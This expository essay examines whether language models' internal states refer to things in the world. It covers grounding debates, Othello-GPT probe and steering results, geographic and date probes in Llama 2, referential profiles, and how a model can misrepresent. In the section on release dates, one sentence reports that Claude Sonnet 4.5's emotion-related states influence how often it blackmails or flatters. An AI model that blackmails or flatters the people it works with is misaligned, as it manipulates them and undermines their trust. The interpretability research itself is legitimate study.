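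Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can represent the world without cameras or a body, and that having them isn't enough. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels. A language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves. But in a later blog post, they single out systems such as Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. This supports the claim that a robot can refer to the brackets it sorts, though its training matters more than its camera.

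Other philosophers reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could do just as well without referential grounding. If they could, we wouldn't need grounding to explain their success. Coelho Mollo and Millière have to show that some states survived training *because* they carried information about the world, which is partly an empirical question.

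### Meaning as a role

Piantadosi and Hill, who replied to the octopus example, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. Their example is "postage stamp". Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass, or bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities. They know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

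Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its **conceptual role**, the way it relates to other concepts. Their example is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without strictly defining any of them. Most people can't say much about what force ultimately is, but they can still think meaningfully about the equation. On this view, we should find out whether a model has the concept of a stamp by studying how its internal states affect one another. A model can learn the relations between concepts from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as we can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

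This explains how a model could know a lot about stamps without having seen one. But Putnam's argument about shuffling objects suggests that roles alone don't determine what the states are about, because the same pattern of relations can fit different things.

The board game Othello is a small example. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, the trapped discs change colour. Black moves first and can open on D3, C4, E6 or F5. Rotating the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it across either diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged. The rotation swaps D3 with E6, one reflection swaps it with C4, and the other swaps it with F5. All four squares therefore play exactly the same role in the game.

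Internal states that perfectly mirrored these roles would fit the board in four different ways, and would also fit 64 towns that switched allegiance between two parties by the same rules. Something besides the roles has to make a particular state represent D3, such as its being caused by a move to D3. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role. But reference is hardly optional for a name like "Peano", so they still need to explain how such names refer.

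### A board inside the model

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn about an Othello board without receiving it as input. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that their model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with no rules and no indication that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has eight layers and about 25 million adjustable parameters, and it was trained on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

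Li and colleagues could predict what was on each square from the model's vectors. But they used nonlinear probes, which can do complicated calculations of their own. The moves determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from any vector that recorded only the moves.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear probe also works if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how much this difference matters by comparing probes on the model's vectors with probes given only where each player had placed discs, not which discs had later changed colour. The table gives the proportion of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly.

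| What the probe had to predict | From disc placements alone | From the model's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8% | 98.6% |

The vectors were no more useful than a list of placements for identifying discs as black or white. But they did contain the results of captures when discs were classed as "mine" or "theirs", and the model must have computed those results itself.

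The states therefore don't match how most people would describe an Othello board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien" to us. This is a mild example, since we can easily understand the difference between "mine" and "black", but researchers might have missed the pattern if they had looked only for colours.

None of this shows that the model *uses* the information. To test that, researchers change the vectors and check whether the model's predictions change too. For example, they can push the part of a vector that corresponds to an empty square in the direction that normally corresponds to one of the current player's discs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how such changes alter the model's predictions to suit the new position. It also reports that shallower models don't use their board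 information in this way. A researcher can still read the board from their vectors, but the board state doesn't guide their choice of moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds a test of whether the model stores more than one copy of the board. A linear probe fitted to 50,000 games identified the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy in 10,000 new games. The researchers then deleted the directions the probe relied on and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three options. The vectors at that layer therefore held only one copy of the board that a linear probe could read, although a more complicated pattern might have survived the deletion.

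Coelho Mollo and Millière take Othello-GPT as evidence that learning to predict sequences can give a model's internal states a function that concerns more than language. The states are correct only if they match the position in the game. A sceptic can reply that the position is a fact about the list of moves, just as the number of vowels is a fact about a sentence, and that the random games involved no physical board or players. Othello-GPT is good evidence that training can produce states that track a hidden structure, but weaker evidence that such states can be about things outside the training data.

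### Places, dates and word associations

Real places are a better test. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and historical figures and fitted linear probes to the resulting vectors. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on the locations of places around the world. Gurnee and Tegmark called what they found "the basic ingredients of a world model".

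Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this depended on a language model. Older programs give each word one fixed vector, based on which words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people. The scores were 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, although no network had processed the names.

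The likely reason is that texts about neighbouring places mention similar languages, customs and weather, and texts about people from one era share its vocabulary. Llama 2 did considerably better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. All the probes did poorly at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Barenholtz also used fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people who share a name, and these did as well as Llama-2-7B on years of death.

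Barenholtz concludes that being able to decode a fact doesn't show that a model represents it. The vectors still carry information about places. Even a fixed vector for "Marseille" carries some, because people who knew about Marseille wrote the texts it was learned from. The result shows that such information arises easily, so representing a place must take more than carrying information about it.

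A real map provides guidance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1940s in which the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Whether language models have anything similar is still contested.

### From reading a state to changing it

Suppose h is one of a model's vectors, and d is a direction of length 1 that seems to correspond to some fact. Researchers can **steer** the model by moving h along d, or **ablate** the direction by removing whatever h contains of it:

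steering: h′ = h + s·d

ablation: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

Here s is the size of the push and μ is the average vector. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both methods to a direction that distinguishes one human language from another. As a comparison, it also pushes the vectors equally far in random directions. If a random push had the same effect, the output would have changed only because the researchers had disturbed the model.

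Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, using data from Gurnee and Tegmark. In Llama-2-7B, the dates lay along a curve that bent through several dimensions, with the decades roughly separate. Adding vectors that followed this curve could steer the model to complete a sentence about a work's release date with a chosen year.

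Researchers can work out a date from the vectors, and the vectors also affect which date the model gives. Barenholtz's comparison concerned only what probes can read. Studies of emotion have found similar effects on behaviour. Barenholtz's fixed vectors could identify twelve emotions in stories that never named them, but they couldn't reproduce another finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5, that its emotion-related states influence how often it blackmails or flatters.

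Even successful steering can mislead. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that steering may produce the expected output without recreating any state that the model enters by itself. Similarly, an electrode can make someone's arm rise without giving them the intention to raise it.

The paper uses a stricter test, in which a model follows a series of moves and reports the position after each one. Suppose the positions are hours on a clock. The model has reached three o'clock, and a researcher changes its internal state to the one for seven o'clock. If the next move is two hours forward, the model should report nine. Making it say "seven" would be much less informative, because it wouldn't show that the rest of the calculation treated the changed state as a position.

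The table sets these results against the conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation.

| Condition | Evidence needed | Othello-GPT | Release dates in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A probe works on new examples | Yes | Yes |
| Causal role | Changing the state changes the output to match | Yes | Yes |
| Function | Training preserved the state because it carried this information | Plausible, since legal moves depend on the position | Possible, if predicting text can supply a function |
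| Possibility of error | The state can fail in that function | Yes, if it has the function | Yes, if it has the function |

Probing and steering experiments cannot establish a state's function on their own, because its function depends on its history. A model whose parameters had reached the same values by chance would give identical results, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states would represent nothing, like Swampman's on Millikan's account. Evidence about function would have to come from training. For instance, researchers could show that the board states appeared as the model's predictions improved and that the improvement depended on them.

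### Referential profiles

So far, the question has been whether or not a model's state is about a thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this yes-or-no question makes reference look too much like a single hook between a word and an object. We can't see into other people's minds, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by what they can do with the word, such as describe the city, distinguish it from the Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a **referential profile**.

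Different parts of a profile matter in different contexts. "Paris" calls for one set of connections in a sentence about capitals, another in a sentence about the Louvre, and another in a sentence about the attacks of 2015. Rhee describes how a model could select among them. Earlier words change the vector h at the current position, and the model then gives each possible next token v a score:

score of v = h·e_v + b_v

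Here e_v is a vector the model has learned for the token, and b_v is a constant. The score is high when h and e_v point in similar directions. h should align well with the vector for "France" after "Paris is the capital of", but not after "Paris, Texas, is".

Rhee's evidence comes mostly from interventions. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is a pattern in the model's internal activity. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The model receives the bridge's name as several tokens, so it must have learned to treat them as a unit. Other researchers found neurons in BERT that help it complete statements of the same fact, such as the capital of France, across different wordings. Changing the activity of these neurons can affect whether the model produces the fact.

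Profiles let us ask more precisely which distinctions a model makes and which internal states it uses to make them. For example, a model might reliably connect Paris with France but confuse two cities called Paris when a question is about local taxes. It would be misleading to say simply that the model's state does or doesn't refer to Paris.

However, a profile can't replace the connection with the world, because on its own it is a pattern of roles that another city in a duplicate world could fit equally well. Rhee accepts this and relies on a causal chain in which Paris affects what people do, their actions affect what they write, and their writing affects the model's parameters. Rhee therefore calls any reference a model achieves "derivative" and denies that it involves human understanding.

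The Golden Gate Bridge experiment also does not settle the feature's function. Amplifying the feature makes the model write about the bridge, which we would expect if the feature represented the bridge, but also if its function were only to make certain words more likely.

### Being wrong by its own standard

Rhee suggests that models often hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods, because the wrong profile has become active. But this explanation needs a standard that makes the profile wrong. If the only standard is that people dislike the answer, the model hasn't made a mistake of its own, just as a wall makes no mistake when a stain on it misleads someone.

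Carrying information can't provide the standard for whether a state represents something correctly. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes, Dretske used the term so that a state can't carry the information that something is true if it is false. A function can provide a standard. A bee's dance is supposed to show where nectar is, so it misrepresents when the nectar has gone. But it is difficult to say what a language model's internal states are supposed to do.

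According to an argument in *Are language models rational?* (2024), a language model's internal states are supposed to help it fit its training data. The simplest way to fit the data might be with a false picture of the world, and the states that make up this picture wouldn't be defective just because it was false. For example, if a model were trained on thousands of articles that credited Peano with Gödel's theorem, a state that linked Peano with the theorem would be working exactly as it should.

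Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree about a model that has only learned to predict text about Peano. But if later training rewarded factual accuracy, the same state would fail at its new function, though it could still be correct by the standard of the earlier training. Which standard applies depends on which stage of training explains why the model still has that state, and the state may have both functions at once.

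In Othello-GPT the two standards can't conflict, because a model that represents the position wrongly will sooner or later predict moves badly. Suppose a white disc has just turned black, but the model's state for that square is still the one that normally goes with white. The model then predicts an illegal move that would be legal if the disc were still white. When researchers correct the state and change nothing else, the model stops predicting the illegal move. If training preserved such states because they tracked the squares, this state misrepresented the board by the model's own standard.

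*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early study of models that read about simple changing situations, could recover a complete description of the situation from the models' internal states at most 53.8% of the time. It left open whether the models' wrong predictions came from errors in these states or had another source.

A model's output can also be false when its internal state is accurate. If a user asks a chatbot for a story set in a world where Peano proved Gödel's theorem, the chatbot will write that he did, which is false of the real Peano. Its internal states might still link the theorem with Gödel, and might allow it to answer correctly when the user asks who really proved it.
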